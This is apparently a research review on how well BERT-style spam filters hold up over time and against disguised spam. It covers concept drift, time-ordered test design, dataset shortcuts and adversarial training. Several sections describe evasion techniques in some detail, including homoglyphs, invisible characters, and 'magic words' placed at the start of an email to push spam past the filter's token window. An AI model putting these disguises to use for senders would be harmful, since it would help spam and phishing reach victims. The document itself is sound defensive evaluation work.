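Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of how a language-model spam filter ages. They trained four filters with the same multilingual BERT architecture and settings, and without adversarial training. The 2012 filter was trained on 80% of the UCI collection, which contains 747 spam and 4,827 ham messages. The training data for the 2015 filter added ExAIS, a dataset gathered by hand from 20 users. The 2018 data added spam that people had posted on Twitter and Weibo before 2019, and the 2021 data added such posts up to the end of 2021.

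The table gives each filter's recall on the UCI and ExAIS test messages and on spam posted in the first quarter of each later year.

| Test spam | 2012 filter | 2015 filter | 2018 filter | 2021 filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI (2012) | 99.03% | 97.87% | 98.07% | 97.10% |
| ExAIS (2015) | 62.56% | 88.71% | 89.47% | 88.20% |
| 2018 | 76.12% | 72.64% | 99.00% | 99.50% |
| 2019 | 77.67% | 68.41% | 99.05% | 100% |
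| 2020 | 60.34% | 52.29% | 98.77% | 99.66% |
| 2021 | 82.60% | 73.48% | 98.65% | 99.49% |
| 2022 | 70.97% | 66.18% | 98.69% | 99.85% |
| 2023 | 78.13% | 70.27% | 98.28% | 100% |

Li and colleagues summarize the first column as a fall from 99.03% to less than 80%, which they attribute to concept drift. The first quarter of 2021 is slightly above 80%. However, several features of the table suggest that age is not the main cause of the fall.

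The 2012 filter had higher recall on spam from 2023 than on spam from 2018. If age were the main cause of its decline, recall should have kept falling as the messages got newer. Its second-worst result was on ExAIS, which is in English like its training data and only three years newer. Moving to a different collection of messages apparently reduced recall more than a further eight years did.

Ageing also doesn't easily explain the 2015 filter's results. It had newer training data than the 2012 filter and about four times as much spam to train on, yet it caught less spam in every quarter from 2018 onwards. Perhaps the additional ham in its training data made it less likely to flag any message. A count of false alarms could have settled this, but the later test sets contain only spam.

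The old and new messages also differ in language. The UCI messages are in English, but about 96% of the Weibo spam is in Chinese, and only 35% of the Twitter spam is in English. Across both sources, less than a fifth of the spam from 2018 to 2023 is in English, so the 2012 filter was mostly judging messages in languages it had no labeled examples of. BERT's multilingual pretraining helps with this, but a bank's spam filter for English-speaking customers would not normally face such a change of language. Li and colleagues do not break the results down by language, so the sharp dip in early 2020 could reflect new scams, a different mix of languages or both.

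The 2018 filter's recall fell by less than a point in four years. Its results from 2019 onwards are a proper time-ordered test, but its 2018 result and the 2021 filter's results up to 2021 come from years that were in the training data. Both filters could have scored well by recognizing a message's language or source instead of signs of a scam. All the ham they trained on was in English and came from UCI or ExAIS, while everything from Twitter and Weibo was spam. A rule that flagged every message not in English would have caught more than 80% of the later spam. A program had also converted the Twitter and Weibo messages from screenshots to text, and its typical errors could have revealed their source.

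Some evidence suggests that the filters did rely on such shortcuts. A filter trained on the full version of these data wrongly flagged most of the ham once the test included ordinary tweets. The 2018 filter may well have learned things about spam that were still useful in 2023, but we can't tell from its 98.28% recall how much of its success came from that and how much came from recognizing where the messages were collected.

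### Email filters from 2000 to 2016

In the Oregon thesis, Nachenahalli Bhuthegowda ran a similar experiment on email with a much simpler model, logistic regression. It does the same calculation as the last step of a BERT filter, but directly on single words, pairs of adjacent words, and the hour and weekday the email arrived. Each filter was trained on Enron ham and one year's spam, then tested on the other years.

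The filter trained on spam from 2000 lost accuracy rapidly after 2001, then leveled off. The filters trained on spam from 2005, 2010 or 2015 remained quite accurate in every year, including earlier ones. A filter trained on all years together did better than any of these. The thesis presents the accuracies only as graphs.

The thesis gives two possible reasons for the early filter's decline. Guenter's archive holds far less spam from 2000 than from later years, and the vocabulary of spam changed a great deal after 2000. SpamDam's 2012 filter was also trained on a small amount of old spam, about 600 messages (80% of 747). In both studies, the filter that aged worst had the least spam to learn from. Training an old filter on a large amount of old spam from the same source would have separated the two explanations, but neither study did this.

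The stable results are also less impressive than they look, because the ham never changed and a filter could do well by recognizing Enron's mail. In the filter trained on all years, "dave" and "daren" were among the strongest signs of ham, which the thesis attributes to the dataset. Real ham from 2015 would have contained newer names, products and writing habits. The thesis is reasonable evidence that much email spam kept recognizable features for a decade, even for a model that only counts words. It provides very little evidence about how well BERT would work as spam changes, or about false alarms in a modern inbox.

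### Public models and the Smishtank test

More recently, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* tested public spam models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The seven best missed between 9.44% and 31.77% of the spam in the study's corpus, while a BERT model trained on that corpus missed 1.06%. Six of the seven wrongly flagged less than 0.7% of the legitimate messages. The paper tentatively suggests that the public models learned from older spam and don't recognize newer kinds.

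That may be partly right, but nobody knows what the public models were trained on. The researchers also trained and tested their own model on random halves of one collection, which gave it an advantage because both halves contained messages from the same sources. The errors do not point clearly to new scams either. The researchers sorted 200 spam messages that the public models had missed as a group. More than half were promotions, and when the models decided by majority vote, none of the missed messages concerned COVID-19. Promotional texts often resemble messages that customers have agreed to receive, so they are hard to classify in any year.

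The study's BERT model did far better on Smishtank, a collection of phishing texts submitted by the public and published in 2024. After the researchers removed duplicates and messages without a suitable label, 913 phishing texts remained, and BERT caught 910 of them (99.67%). At first sight this contradicts SpamDam, because the filter's detection rate barely fell on spam from a new source.

However, the filter was recent. Its training corpus contains messages from 2012 to 2024, so it could have learned from the same year's campaigns that appear in Smishtank. To compare the two collections, the researchers used a language model to turn each message into a vector, then found the closest spam message in their own corpus to each Smishtank message. The cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) averaged 0.675. It was above 0.5 for 852 of the 913 messages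 and above 0.8 for 14.9%. Most of the test messages were therefore fairly similar to a spam message in the corpus, but relatively few were near-copies.

The 61 messages below 0.5 are more informative. The filter missed only three messages in total, so it caught at least 58 of these 61. This is good evidence that it recognized more than familiar wording. However, a sample of 61 leaves a wide margin of error, and a message can differ from the training data without being newer.

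Smishtank also contains no ham, so a filter that flagged every message would have caught all 913. This BERT model rarely flagged ham in the study's main test, so it was not flagging everything, but the Smishtank test cannot show how it would treat legitimate messages from the same period. The test also did not use the hardened version of the model or disguise any of the texts. The result supports only the conclusion that an ordinary BERT filter trained on broad, recent data can recognize phishing texts from a source not in that data.

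### When an old filter should get worse

Research on other text tasks suggests that language models don't decay simply because time passes. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (Agarwal and Nenkova, 2022) tested several English-language tasks in which the correct label does not depend on the date. Models got worse on newer text in some tasks, but deterioration was not a concern in others. Even so, models trained on more recent data did better on recent text in every case.

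Those two findings are compatible because one compares the same model on old and new messages, and the other compares an old model with a newer one on the same new messages. SpamDam's table allows both comparisons. The 2018 filter's performance barely changes between 2019 and 2023, but on the 2023 messages it misses 1.72% of the spam, while the 2021 filter misses none. So a filter can perform as well as it used to and still fall behind what retraining would achieve, though both of these filters may have been recognizing the source.

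Spam resembles those stable tasks in some ways. An unsolicited loan offer was spam in 2012 and still is, and a pretrained model has learned enough general language to connect "loan" with "credit" or "advance" even if its spam training data contained only one of these words. A filter trained on enough varied data should therefore cope with new campaigns that make a familiar request in new words. The evidence from Smishtank fits this expectation. So do the results for the later email filters in the Oregon thesis, although their ham data has weaknesses.

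But unlike people who write film reviews, spammers change whatever gets blocked, and some copy legitimate messages. Either tactic can quickly reduce a filter's recall, however well the filter handled the previous year's topics.

The clearest warning sign of decay is a small or narrow training set. SpamDam's 2012 filter was trained on about 600 spam messages, in one language and from one collection, and its recall fell by more than 36 points on English messages collected three years later. A filter is also likely to deteriorate when its users switch channels, or when they start receiving legitimate messages unlike any in its training data. In the second case, it would wrongly flag legitimate messages rather than miss spam.

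Filters don't necessarily decay at a steady annual rate. The 2012 filter's recall fell by 17 points between early 2019 and early 2020, then rose by 22 points a year later without any change to the filter. On average, its recall improved slightly from 2018 to 2023. In one quarter, however, it let through two of every five spam messages, which tests at only the start and end of that period would have missed.

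## How robustness over time is measured

A static test set is a fixed collection of messages or adversarial examples that researchers reuse for every model and every year. It takes little work to reuse, and scores are easy to compare because every filter faces the same messages. But a filter can score well on a static set, and a hardened filter can look robust on it, for reasons that won't help with next year's spam. Much of the best evidence on these faults comes from malware detection, where researchers have large public archives of dated apps. Spam research has the same faults, though their effects may differ in size.

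### Later messages in the training data

Researchers often shuffle a collection and use 80% of it for training and 20% for testing. If the collection spans several years, the filter may learn from messages sent in 2024 and then classify messages sent in 2019. This gives it an advantage it wouldn't have in real use, where future messages aren't available for training.

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much better Android malware detectors score when training and test data are split at random rather than by date. It trained and tested two published detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Scores were reported as F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). With random splits, F1 was 0.91 for Drebin and 0.83 for MaMaDroid. When the detectors trained on apps from 2014 and classified apps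 from 2015 and 2016, F1 fell to 0.58 for Drebin and 0.32 for MaMaDroid.

Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split is likely to put at least one member of every family in the training data. The same happens with spam campaigns. Suppose a collection contains five variants of one message, and each has an 80% chance of going into the training set. If one variant is in the test set, there is a 99.8% chance (1 − 0.2⁴) that at least one of the other four is in the training set. By contrast, when a new campaign starts, a filter in use has seen none of its messages.

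Near-copies can also make a filter look robust to disguises. The visible misspellings in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, for example, leave links and phone numbers unchanged. If the training data contain another message with the same link, the filter can recognize the link even when the words around it are badly misspelled.

Splitting the messages by date prevents most overlap between the training and test sets, but a campaign that runs past the cut-off date still leaves near-copies in both. A tester can keep each group of near-copies in one set, or report results for new and continuing campaigns separately. Reporting them separately is more informative because filters in use also receive spam from old campaigns.

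### Ham and spam from different places

SpamDam's filters may have learned to recognize where messages came from instead of signs of spam, and filters trained on other collections could do the same. Ling-Spam is a public collection of 2,827 emails, of which 468 are spam, and its ham comes mainly from a mailing list for linguists. Enron-Spam's ham is Enron's business mail. A filter could do well on Ling-Spam by treating any email about grammar as ham and the rest as spam, but it would mark nearly all legitimate email to non-linguists as spam.

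If the spam and ham in a training set come from different periods, a filter can also learn to separate them by date. Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009), in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*, tested this with a logistic regression filter on about 160,000 messages that one person received over eight months. The test messages always came from the latest month. Trained on older ham and recent spam, the filter missed almost no spam but wrongly flagged a lot of ham, even when the training ham was only a month or two older than the spam. It had learned to recognize new messages instead of spam, so it flagged ham in the test set because those messages were new.

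The researchers trained the same filter to tell new messages from old ones so they could find the signs it was using. These included server names, software versions, time-based message identifiers, and seasonal remarks such as thanks for a good year. Removing explicit dates from the headers made no measurable difference. After they also removed the other signs, the filter could learn from ham and spam of different ages without this problem.

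Many of these signs are in the headers, which a text-only filter doesn't use. But replies quote dates in the body, and a message's topic can also indicate when it was sent. Martins da Cruz and Cormack mention spam about the 2008 US presidential election, and ham from newsletters that the recipient had subscribed to in a particular month. They doubt that anyone can remove every such sign.

They also warn against using Enron mail to study change over time. In the version they examined, ham jumped from 2,630 messages in September 2001 to 10,413 in October, as the company was collapsing. A time-ordered test spanning that period would partly measure how a filter handles the effects of the collapse.

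Pendlebury and colleagues found a similar effect in malware. When the harmless and malicious apps came from different periods, F1 was 0.77 for Drebin and 0.65 for MaMaDroid, compared with 0.58 and 0.32 in the realistic test. The mismatch inflated these scores because the test set had the same mismatch as the training set, so the shortcut worked and would go unnoticed. It ruined the score in the email experiment because the test ham and spam came from the same month, so the shortcut failed.

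A filter that relies on the source should seem unusually robust to disguised spelling, because misspelling "free" does not make an advert look more like a linguist's email, and using Cyrillic letters makes it look even less like one. The same filter should be easy to fool by adding words typical of its ham, so a robustness test that includes only misspellings and lookalike letters will miss this weakness.

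### The "magic word" study

Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, ran a test that comes close to checking this. They fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on Enron-Spam and on Ling-Spam, then added a small set of "magic words" to the test spam, either as a bare list or worked into sentences. These words appear in a collection's legitimate messages but never in its spam. Tang and Li chose them using a simpler, older type of filter, so the attack was not tailored to either language model.

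When the added text was at the start of the email, every filter missed all of the spam. When it was after the first sentence, the filters missed between 27% and 53%. When it was at the end, they missed between 1% and 12%, not much more than the 0% to 11% they missed with no attack.

Many of the words are linguistics terms or names connected with Enron. Mentioning a company's in-house software in an advert should not change the decision of a filter that has learned what spam looks like, but it probably would if the filter had instead learned to recognize Enron's mail. The results therefore look like evidence that two widely used collections let filters use a message's source as a shortcut for classifying it.

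The attack may have worked by pushing the spam out of the filters' view. The filters read only the first 32 tokens of each email, and tokenizers split rare names and technical terms into several tokens, so text added at the start could fill most or all of that space. This would explain why the attack always worked when the text was added at the start and hardly ever when it was added at the end, where most of it would have fallen outside the 32 tokens. Tang and Li suggest instead that early words shape how the model interprets later ones. Adding neutral text of the same length would have helped to separate these explanations, but they report no such test.

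The missing spam text cannot fully explain the attack's success. When the filters received only the added words, they labeled them ham every time, and some spam got through even when its first sentence was still in the input. The study is therefore fair evidence that the filters treated the collections' own vocabulary as a sign of ham, but it is poor evidence of how often the attack would beat a filter that reads whole emails.

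The Ling-Spam figures are also imprecise, because a fifth of the collection contains only about 94 spam messages. Neither language model was adversarially trained, and Tang and Li do not describe a time-ordered split. The study is useful as a warning about the two collections, which many robustness studies could use, but it provides no direct evidence on whether adversarial training stays effective as spam changes.

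One direct check for source shortcuts is to test the filter on ham and spam from other sources, as dataset-swap experiments do. Another, used by Martins da Cruz and Cormack, is to train a model to predict where or when each ham message originated. If the model does this easily, the text contains clues that a spam filter could also use.

### What the language model has already read

The Enron and Ling-Spam emails have been public for about two decades. The training data of a language model trained on a large web crawl may include some of them, possibly with their labels. The model could then classify those emails from memory when tested on them. This is unlikely for BERT, which Google pretrained on books and Wikipedia, but a real possibility for larger and newer models. Developers rarely publish a model's full training data, so outsiders usually cannot rule it out.

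Pretraining can also undermine a time-ordered test, even if the pretraining text contains no test messages. Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model on spam from 2018 and tests it on spam from 2021. If the model's pretraining text runs to 2023, it may include news reports and official warnings about the scams of 2021. The model could then have learned about those scams even though the spam used for fine-tuning predates them. SpamDam's "2012 filter" had a mild form of this advantage, since it started from a version of BERT, and BERT dates from 2018.

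The remedy is to test on messages newer than both the pretraining text and the spam training data. For a current model, this may leave only a few months of mail. A study that uses older mail can still compare two filters built on the same pretrained model, because both had the same pretraining text, but it may underestimate how fast the filters lose effectiveness.

### Adversarial examples that no longer fit the filter

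Static test sets of adversarial examples can exaggerate the benefit of adversarial training. Each example is a message that someone altered until it fooled a particular filter. Since that filter gets every example wrong, nearly any other filter will do better, including an adversarially trained one. Some of the improvement might appear even if the developer retrained the old filter on the same data with a different random starting point. Few testers run that control, although it requires only one more training run.

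Whether an adversarial example also fools another filter depends on how that filter processes text. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* cites earlier research which found that a text made to fool one model may fail on a second, even when texts made for the second fool the first, and that the tokenizer made the most difference. This makes sense for misspellings, because a misspelling that makes a tokenizer split "account" into misleading fragments works only on tokenizers that split it in the same places.

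The same paper tested its hardened BERT on examples prepared beforehand from 300 spam messages. The scores show that the filter learned to handle those examples, but not how it would perform if a sender probed it to find new ones.

The gap can be large, as Yoo and Qi showed with fresh attacks on their hardened film-review model. In malware detection, *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that examples made for a substitute detector evaded the real target 43.3% of the time, while an attack that could respond to the target's outputs evaded it 78.8% of the time.

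Adaptive attacks avoid this fault because they target the current filter and its defences. Suppose a developer adds a step that converts Cyrillic lookalikes to Latin letters before tokenization. Every old Cyrillic homoglyph example now fails, but an adaptive attacker would try lookalikes from other alphabets that the conversion table omits, or insert spaces instead.

The strength of the evidence from an adaptive attack depends on what the attacker is allowed to do, so a tester should report the permitted alterations, the number of tries per message, and what the filter reveals after each try. In their main comparison, McFadden and colleagues allowed the attacker 20 tries per app and revealed only the detector's verdict. To measure how much adversarial training had helped, however, they gave the attacker full access to the detector. They argue that without this access, a low success rate might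 mean only that the attacker had trouble finding a weakness.

Tests that give the attacker full access to the filter may overstate the immediate danger, because spammers don't normally have that access, but they are still useful for comparing hardened filters. It is sensible to report results for attackers with full access and with limited access, because a filter that looks strong only against poorly informed attackers may fail once spammers have had a few months to experiment.

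### The share of spam in the test

Many test sets are half spam and half ham. This makes the two error rates equally easy to measure, but it distorts precision, which depends on the share of spam. With recall R, false-positive rate F and a spam share of π, precision is

R × π / (R × π + F × (1 − π)).

A filter's precision can fall when spam becomes rarer, even if the filter itself does not change. The hardened BERT in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* had a recall of 98.66% and a false-positive rate of 0.82%. At those rates, if half of 100,000 incoming messages are spam, the filter catches 49,330 of them and wrongly flags 410 ham messages, so its precision is 49,330 / 49,740, or 99.18%. If only 5% are spam, it catches 4,933 and wrongly flags 779, so its precision is 4,933 / 5,712, or 86.36%.

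| Share of spam | Spam caught | Ham wrongly flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,330 | 410 | 99.18% | 0.989 |
| 20% | 19,732 | 656 | 96.78% | 0.977 |
| 10% | 9,866 | 738 | 93.04% | 0.958 |
| 5% | 4,933 | 779 | 86.36% | 0.921 |

F1 depends on the share of spam in the test data, so it can change over time even if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. If the share of spam fell from 50% to 5% over two years, F1 would fall, which would look like decay. If the share rose, the change could hide real decay. It is safer to plot recall and the false-positive rate separately, and to calculate precision for the spam share that users actually face.

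An unrealistic mix of classes can hide almost the whole effect of time. In an extreme example from Pendlebury and colleagues, MaMaDroid's F1 in a properly time-ordered test was 0.32 when malware made up 10% of both the training and test data, and 0.96 when it made up 90% of both. Flagging every app as malware would have scored 0.947 on the second test.

### Building a time-ordered test

Pendlebury and colleagues turned these lessons into three conditions. In terms of spam, they are:

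- Every training message must be older than every test message.
- In each test period, the ham and the spam must come from the same dates.
- The share of spam in the test data must be close to the share in real traffic.

The third condition applies only to the test data. Developers may train on any mix of spam and legitimate messages, though a larger share of spam generally raises recall and lowers precision. Pendlebury and colleagues also recommend a test window longer than the training window, divided into periods such as months. Each period needs enough messages for a reliable result. Their graphs drop sharply at the end partly because the last three months contain too few apps.

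Their conditions are about ordinary drift, so a test of hardening needs some additions. One workable procedure is this:

1. Train an ordinary filter and a hardened filter on the same older messages. Set both thresholds to give the same false-positive rate on the most recent ham in that older data.
2. For each later month, run both filters on unaltered ham and spam, and record recall and the false-positive rate.
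3. Attack that month's spam afresh, separately for each filter, with the same permitted alterations and number of tries. Record the attack success rate.
4. Repeat the whole test with a different starting date.

Setting the threshold on older data matters because a filter in use cannot be tuned on future mail. Comparing the hardened filter with an ordinary one shows whether hardening still helps, since the attack success rate can rise over time for both. Using a second starting date makes the result less likely to depend on chance, which is why McFadden and colleagues average their results over two training years.

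Testers can generate new attacks on each month's spam, which lets both the messages and the disguises change. Keeping the attack method fixed shows how well old tricks work on new topics. If the attacker can also learn new tricks, the test is closer to real conditions but harder to interpret, because a rise in successful attacks could come from newer spam or a better attacker. Testers can separate these two causes by running both versions.

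This procedure still needs reliable dates and labels. Pendlebury and colleagues stopped at December 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts on an app take about a year to settle. User reports of spam are also unreliable, because some recipients report newsletters they signed up for and others never report anything. The size of the correction also varies by field. The extended version of *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) repeated the Android study with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 and added tests on Windows programs and PDF files, where drift was less pronounced. The drop from 0.91 to 0.58 in Android malware therefore can't be used to predict the drop for spam filters.

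### Summarizing a curve with one number

A test over 24 months gives 24 scores per filter, which makes filters awkward to compare. Pendlebury and colleagues summarize them as the area under time, or AUT. If f(k) is the score in period k and there are N periods, then

AUT = 1/(N − 1) × Σ (f(k) + f(k+1))/2, summed over k from 1 to N − 1.

AUT is calculated by averaging each pair of neighboring scores, then averaging the results. A perfect filter would have an AUT of 1. For scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.70, the pair averages are 0.90 and 0.775, so AUT is 0.8375. The plain average of the three scores is slightly lower, at 0.833, because AUT gives the first and last periods half the weight of the others.

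On this measure, a third Android detector, which used deep learning, did best over 24 months, with an AUT of 0.64 for F1, compared with 0.58 for Drebin and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. Drebin did better than the deep-learning detector for the first few months, so the choice between them depends on how soon the detector will be retrained. MaMaDroid would have ranked first by the best scores in the original papers. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, describes similar contradictions in research on network intrusion detection, where careful studies rank different algorithms first, and argues that differences in test design are the simplest explanation.

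McFadden and colleagues apply the same formula to the attack success rate as well as to F1. For the attack success rate, a lower result is better. The example below treats the three scores above as recall and adds invented attack success rates for a hardened filter. The last column is recall × (1 − attack success rate), which assumes that spam the filter missed before the attack is still missed after it.

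| Period | Recall on unaltered spam | Attack success rate | Disguised spam caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AUT | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.73 |

By the third period, the filter lets through more than half the disguised spam, which isn't obvious from either of the first two columns. The attack success rate can even fall as a filter ages, if the filter still catches only spam that is too blatant for any disguise to help.

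AUT also doesn't show whether a filter is getting better or worse. Scores of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95 give 0.8375 too, although that filter is improving. AUT can make the benefit of hardening seem to last longer than it does. Suppose an ordinary filter's attack success rates in the same periods were 0.40, 0.38 and 0.32, which gives an AUT of 0.37. Judged by AUT, hardening cut successful attacks by more than half, but its advantage shrank from 35 percentage points in the first period to 2 in the third. Anyone deciding whether to harden the filter again needs both filters' curves as well as their averages.

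### Reading a robustness claim

These questions cover most of what can go wrong:

- Are all the test messages newer than the training messages, and newer than the language model's pretraining text?
- Do the ham and spam come from the same kind of inbox and the same dates?
- Did the researchers look for near-copies of test messages in the training data?
- Did they attack the hardened filter itself, or reuse examples made for another one?
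- Which alterations could the attacker make, how many tries did it get, and what did the filter reveal?
- What was the false-positive rate, and what precision does it give at a realistic share of spam?
- Did an ordinary filter with the same training messages face the same test?
- Are there results for each period, with the number of messages, as well as an average?

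## Resistance to attacks not seen in training

Developers can't train a filter on a disguise that nobody has used yet, so the value of hardening depends partly on how well it works against held-out attacks. SpamDam could not measure this because it tested the hardened filter only on the families of attack used in training.

### Two attacks in training, seven held out

*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* reports a held-out test on text-message spam. The researchers built three filters from a small BERT model with four layers and 28.8 million weights, and trained them all on the same 57,018 messages. The first filter had no adversarial training. They trained the second on two attacks, inserted letters and invisible characters, which they applied to a tenth of the training spam. They trained the third on all nine of their attacks.

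They then disguised spam from the test set in nine ways and counted how much of it each filter caught. The two-attack filter had not been trained on seven of these attacks. The researchers grouped five of the seven with inserted letters because these attacks visibly change characters or words. They classed the other two, homoglyphs and reordered characters, separately because these exploit how computers encode text.

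| Disguise | Used to harden the two-attack filter? | Unhardened | Two-attack filter | Nine-attack filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.0% | 99.7% | 97.9% |
| Inserted letters | Yes | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Invisible characters | Yes | 94.9% | 98.7% | 94.6% |
| Added spaces | No | 94.1% | 96.4% | 98.7% |
| Deleted letters | No | 95.2% | 98.5% | 98.7% |
| Swapped letters | No | 95.9% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
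| Digits or symbols for letters | No | 96.4% | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Words replaced by similar words | No | 97.2% | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Reordering characters | No | 86.5% | 94.2% | 98.2% |
| Homoglyphs | No | 41.3% | 79.7% | 99.5% |

The two-attack filter came within 2.3 percentage points of the nine-attack filter on the five held-out attacks from the same family, and did slightly better on two of them. It was 19.8 points behind on homoglyphs. The paper concludes that the benefit of adversarial training is "class-bounded", meaning that it carries over to other attacks in the same family but only partly to a different family.

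The same-family result is weaker evidence than it looks. The unhardened filter already caught 94% to 97% of the spam under those five attacks, so even a useless form of hardening would have left only a small gap. A more informative measure is the share of the nine-attack filter's improvement that the two-attack filter also achieved. That share was about two thirds for homoglyphs (38.4 of 58.2 points) and half for added spaces (2.3 of 4.6 points), even though added spaces supposedly belong to the same family as inserted letters. By this measure, hardening carried over at least as well to homoglyphs as to added spaces, though the two-attack filter still missed a fifth of the spam with homoglyphs and only 3.6% of the spam with added spaces.

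The attacks in the visible family were also mild, changing at most one character in each keyword. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) altered about 30% of the characters in the words they selected. Inserting letters lowered the accuracy of their unhardened DistilBERT filter from 97.3% to 63.7%. The two studies used different messages and models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but hardening against single-letter changes may not be enough against a sender who alters more of each word.

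Small differences in the table mean little. The paper says the disguised messages came from a set of 300 spam messages, but several of its percentages, such as 96.94% and 84.95%, are impossible with 300 messages and fit 392 exactly. With either number, one message changes a percentage by about 0.3 points, so some of the gaps amount to a single message. The paper also describes only one training run per filter. Chance differences between runs might explain why the nine-attack filter did worse on invisible characters than the two-attack filter, although both had trained on them. Training on the additional attacks might also have weakened what the nine-attack filter learned about invisible characters.

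The nine-attack filter may also have had the advantage of training on more adversarial examples. Applying nine attacks to a tenth of the spam can produce four and a half times as many examples as applying two. A fairer comparison would have given both filters the same number of adversarial examples.

### Which messages hardened the nine-attack filter

The paper gives conflicting accounts of where the nine-attack filter's adversarial training examples came from, so some may have come from the test set. It states that every adversarial training example came from the training set, but that sentence is in the description of the two-attack filter and may not apply to the nine-attack filter.

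The homoglyph result probably holds even if some test messages were also used for training. If the researchers trained the nine-attack filter on a random tenth of the test spam, its training data would have included about 30 of the 300 messages used for testing. Even if the filter caught all 30 because it had been trained on them, it must still have caught about 99.4% of the other 270 to reach 99.5% overall. Overlap could explain the result only if the training data had included most of the 300 messages, which the paper says the researchers set aside for testing.

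### Recognizing the message or the disguise

The nine-attack filter seems to have learned to treat the disguise itself as a sign of spam, as well as to recognize the underlying message. It caught 97.9% of the undisguised spam and between 98.2% and 99.7% under eight of the nine disguises. The differences amount to only a few messages, but a filter that only recognized the underlying message should not have done better on disguised spam. One of the public models in the same study shows the pattern more strongly, although nothing indicates that its developer hardened it. It caught 78.3% of the undisguised spam and 89.0% of the same spam with inserted letters.

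Treating oddity as evidence of spam could help against new disguises if they also look odd. This may be one reason training on inserted letters and invisible characters helped so much with homoglyphs. But it doesn't help against spam whose text looks normal. The study's disguise tests used only spam, so they can't show how much oddly spelled ham the filter would block as a result.

### Why homoglyphs are harder

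The researchers attribute the remaining gap to encoding. Homoglyphs were the only held-out attack that replaced Latin letters with characters from another script, whereas the visible attacks rearranged or changed characters already found in the filter's training data.

BERT's tokenizer makes this a plausible explanation. It splits a misspelled "account" into a few fragments of Latin letters, which were common in BERT's pretraining text. If one letter is Cyrillic, the tokenizer produces a fragment that appeared mostly in Russian text. If the character isn't in the vocabulary, the whole word becomes a single placeholder for unknown words. Training on inserted letters helps the filter handle unusual Latin fragments but doesn't directly train it to handle Cyrillic ones.

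Invisible and reordering characters also exploit encoding, but they did far less damage to the unhardened filter, probably because standard BERT software removes or blanks out many control characters before splitting the text. Removing the reordering codes leaves text with letters in the wrong order, which resembles an ordinary misspelling. This would explain why the two-attack filter caught 94.2% of the spam with reordering characters, although that attack is outside the paper's visible family.

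The study's results for public models support this account. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, normally uses a tokenizer that works on the underlying bytes and does not clean the text in this way. The RoBERTa filter that did best on undisguised spam caught 99.7% of it, but only 17.6% of spam with invisible characters. A DistilBERT filter by the same developer, with BERT's kind of tokenizer, caught 91.3% of the spam with invisible characters. Both did badly on homoglyphs, with RoBERTa catching 17.6% and DistilBERT 31.9%. These results suggest that attacks are better grouped by what reaches the model after tokenization than by how the sender alters the message, though two public models are too few to prove it.

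### Several different models at once

If a disguise exploits one tokenizer, a filter with a different tokenizer may still catch the message. The researchers therefore combined their two-attack BERT filter with two unhardened models of different design, fastText and an LSTM. FastText represents text by words and parts of words, while an LSTM is a neural network that reads a message one token at a time.

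The paper's most robust rule was to flag a message if any of the three models flagged it. This ensemble caught 88.6% of the spam with homoglyphs, compared with 79.7% for the two-attack filter alone. (The paper's text gives 91.42%, but its table has 88.6%.) It also caught 96.7% of the spam with reordering characters, up from 94.2%.

The LSTM helps here because its tokenizer replaces every word outside its vocabulary with the same placeholder, so a misspelling and a homoglyph both become the same input. On its own, the LSTM caught between 72% and 77% of the spam under every attack except added spaces, where it caught 49.7%.

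Even so, the three models often failed on the same messages. On homoglyphs, the BERT filter missed 20.3% of the spam, the LSTM 27.6% and fastText 66.6%. All three missed 11.4% of the messages, roughly three times the 3.7% or so expected if their errors were independent (0.203 × 0.276 × 0.666). Some messages are probably hard for any text filter once the words that mark them as spam are gone.

The ensemble wrongly flagged 2.94% of ham, against 0.82% for the nine-attack filter. Almost all of these errors came from the LSTM, which wrongly flagged 2.90% of ham by itself. If 5% of incoming messages were spam, about 36% of the messages the ensemble flagged would be ham. In the version built entirely from unhardened models, going from three models to seven raised the share of ham wrongly flagged from 2.86% to 11.36%, while the share of homoglyph spam caught rose only from 83.4% to 85.0%.

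These figures also don't show whether the variety of models caused the improvement. The two-attack filter alone might catch more homoglyph spam if its threshold were lowered until it, too, wrongly flagged 2.94% of ham. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

For banking messages and one-time passwords, where losing ham is most harmful, the paper recommends flagging a message only if most or all of the models agree. But the three-model ensemble caught only 48.6% of the homoglyph spam by majority vote and 20.6% when all three had to agree, because the two weaker models outvoted or vetoed the hardened one. An operator who followed this advice would lose less ham but give up most of the protection against this disguise. When the disguise is known in advance, training on it works much better, as the nine-attack filter shows.

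### Removing the disguise before classification

Normalization is an alternative to learning each disguise. A program converts the message to a standard form before the filter sees it, for instance by deleting invisible characters and replacing lookalikes with the Latin letters they imitate. Write n(x) for the normalized version of message x. If an alteration δ disappears in this step, then

n(x + δ) = n(x), and so s(n(x + δ)) = s(n(x)).

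When normalization turns a disguised message back into the original text, the filter gives both versions the same score, whatever its weights are. The attack success rate for that alteration is therefore zero, without any adversarial training. This is true whatever the message is about: a filter might learn to handle homoglyphs in loan adverts but not in next year's scam, whereas a conversion table works equally well on both. Normalization won't help, however, if the filter doesn't recognize the new scam even without a disguise.

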